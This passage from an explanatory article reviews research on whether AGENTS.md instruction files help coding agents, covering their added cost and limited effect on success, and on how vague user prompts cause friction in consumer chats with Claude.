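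The effect on cost was much clearer. Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20 per cent on SWE-bench Lite and 23 per cent on the new tasks. Developers' files raised it by about 19 per cent. GPT-5.2 had the largest increase, from $0.38 to $0.54 per task with the developers' file, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost rose from $1.15 to $1.30.

From the agents' logs, Gloaguen and colleagues found that the agents followed the instructions in the files well, which led them to explore, test and reason more. This may help explain why the agents spent more money without solving clearly more problems. Overviews of the project, which the companies recommend including, didn't help.

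This is good evidence that coding agents don't generally ignore detailed instructions, but not that they follow them literally. A developer who asks for more testing usually wants more testing, and the experiment didn't require agents to choose between an instruction and its purpose. It is closer to the earlier experiments with harmless constraints, and it suggests that the instructions interfered little, if at all, with success.

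Passing the tests also measures only part of what these files are for. A developer may write one so that new code matches the project's style, which tests don't normally check. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that these files include only requirements that aren't already in the project's general documentation, such as unusual conventions.

The new tasks may also have left too little for the AGENTS.md files to add. Many of the original requests were vague, and some had no description, so the researchers had an AI agent rewrite them with detailed specifications. This made the tests fair, but it also supplied information that an AGENTS.md file might have provided in practice.

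Other work complicates the finding about cost. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a study in which the files reduced the running time and token use of OpenAI's Codex agents. That study didn't control for how the file reached the agent. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* tests this separately by comparing agents given the whole file at the start with agents given a hint about where to look things up. But for most of its projects, the hint points to a broader, automatically generated wiki, so a difference between those conditions could come from the content as well as the delivery.

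Newer models may also respond differently from the four that Gloaguen and colleagues tested. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive to AGENTS.md files, which could increase both their benefits and their drawbacks.

### What ordinary users leave out

Most people who chat with an assistant have never written an instruction file, and their prompts tend to specify too little rather than too much. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations from Claude's consumer chat service between 25 April and 9 May 2026. To protect privacy, Anthropic ran the analysis with an automated tool that used a model to label each conversation, and the Stanford researchers saw only grouped results.

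They looked for friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, and found it in 49.7 per cent of conversations. The percentages below are shares of those conversations:

| Source of friction | Share |
|---|---|
| The user said too little and the model then misread the request | 42.0% |
| The model lacked the necessary ability | 28.5% |
| The user said too little | 18.8% |
| The model made something up | 8.3% |
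| Other causes | 2.4% |

The friction was at least partly due to users saying too little in 60.8 per cent of the conversations that had any, or about 30 per cent of all conversations. Most requests were loosely worded to begin with. On a scale from vague goals (low) to precise instructions (high), the most common score was 2.

The labels may not be fully reliable. The researchers checked the labelling instructions by hand on ten conversations for each category. The model's labels matched theirs 56 per cent of the time at first, and they revised the instructions until the labels matched perfectly on the same ten. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be compatible with a true accuracy as low as 74 per cent. Almost any request also looks incomplete after it has gone wrong, so a model that reads whole conversations may attribute too many failures to the user.

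Shao and colleagues don't list over-specified instructions among their sources of friction. If an unnecessary rule spoilt a reply, the labelling model would have had to put that conversation in another category. The study is therefore strong evidence that vague requests are common and cause problems, but it provides little evidence about how often over-specified ones fail.

Over-specified prompts could be more likely to fail than vague ones and still account for far fewer failures, because fewer people write them. Suppose that 60 prompts in 100 are vague and half of those fail, while five are over-specified and four of those fail. Vague prompts would then account for 30 failures and over-specified ones for four.

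Literal reading could also contribute to the largest category. A user who writes "Can you suggest some changes?" but wants the code edited has said too little, and a model that only makes suggestions has misread the request. The same request would cause no friction if the model correctly guessed what the user wanted.

The developers' warnings and the Stanford results also apply to different users. The warnings are mainly for developers with long system prompts and collections of skills, while the study covered consumer chats and excluded Claude Code and Anthropic's other agent products. A company could get better answers by deleting half of its old system prompt, while a chat user could get them by adding two sentences about what they want.
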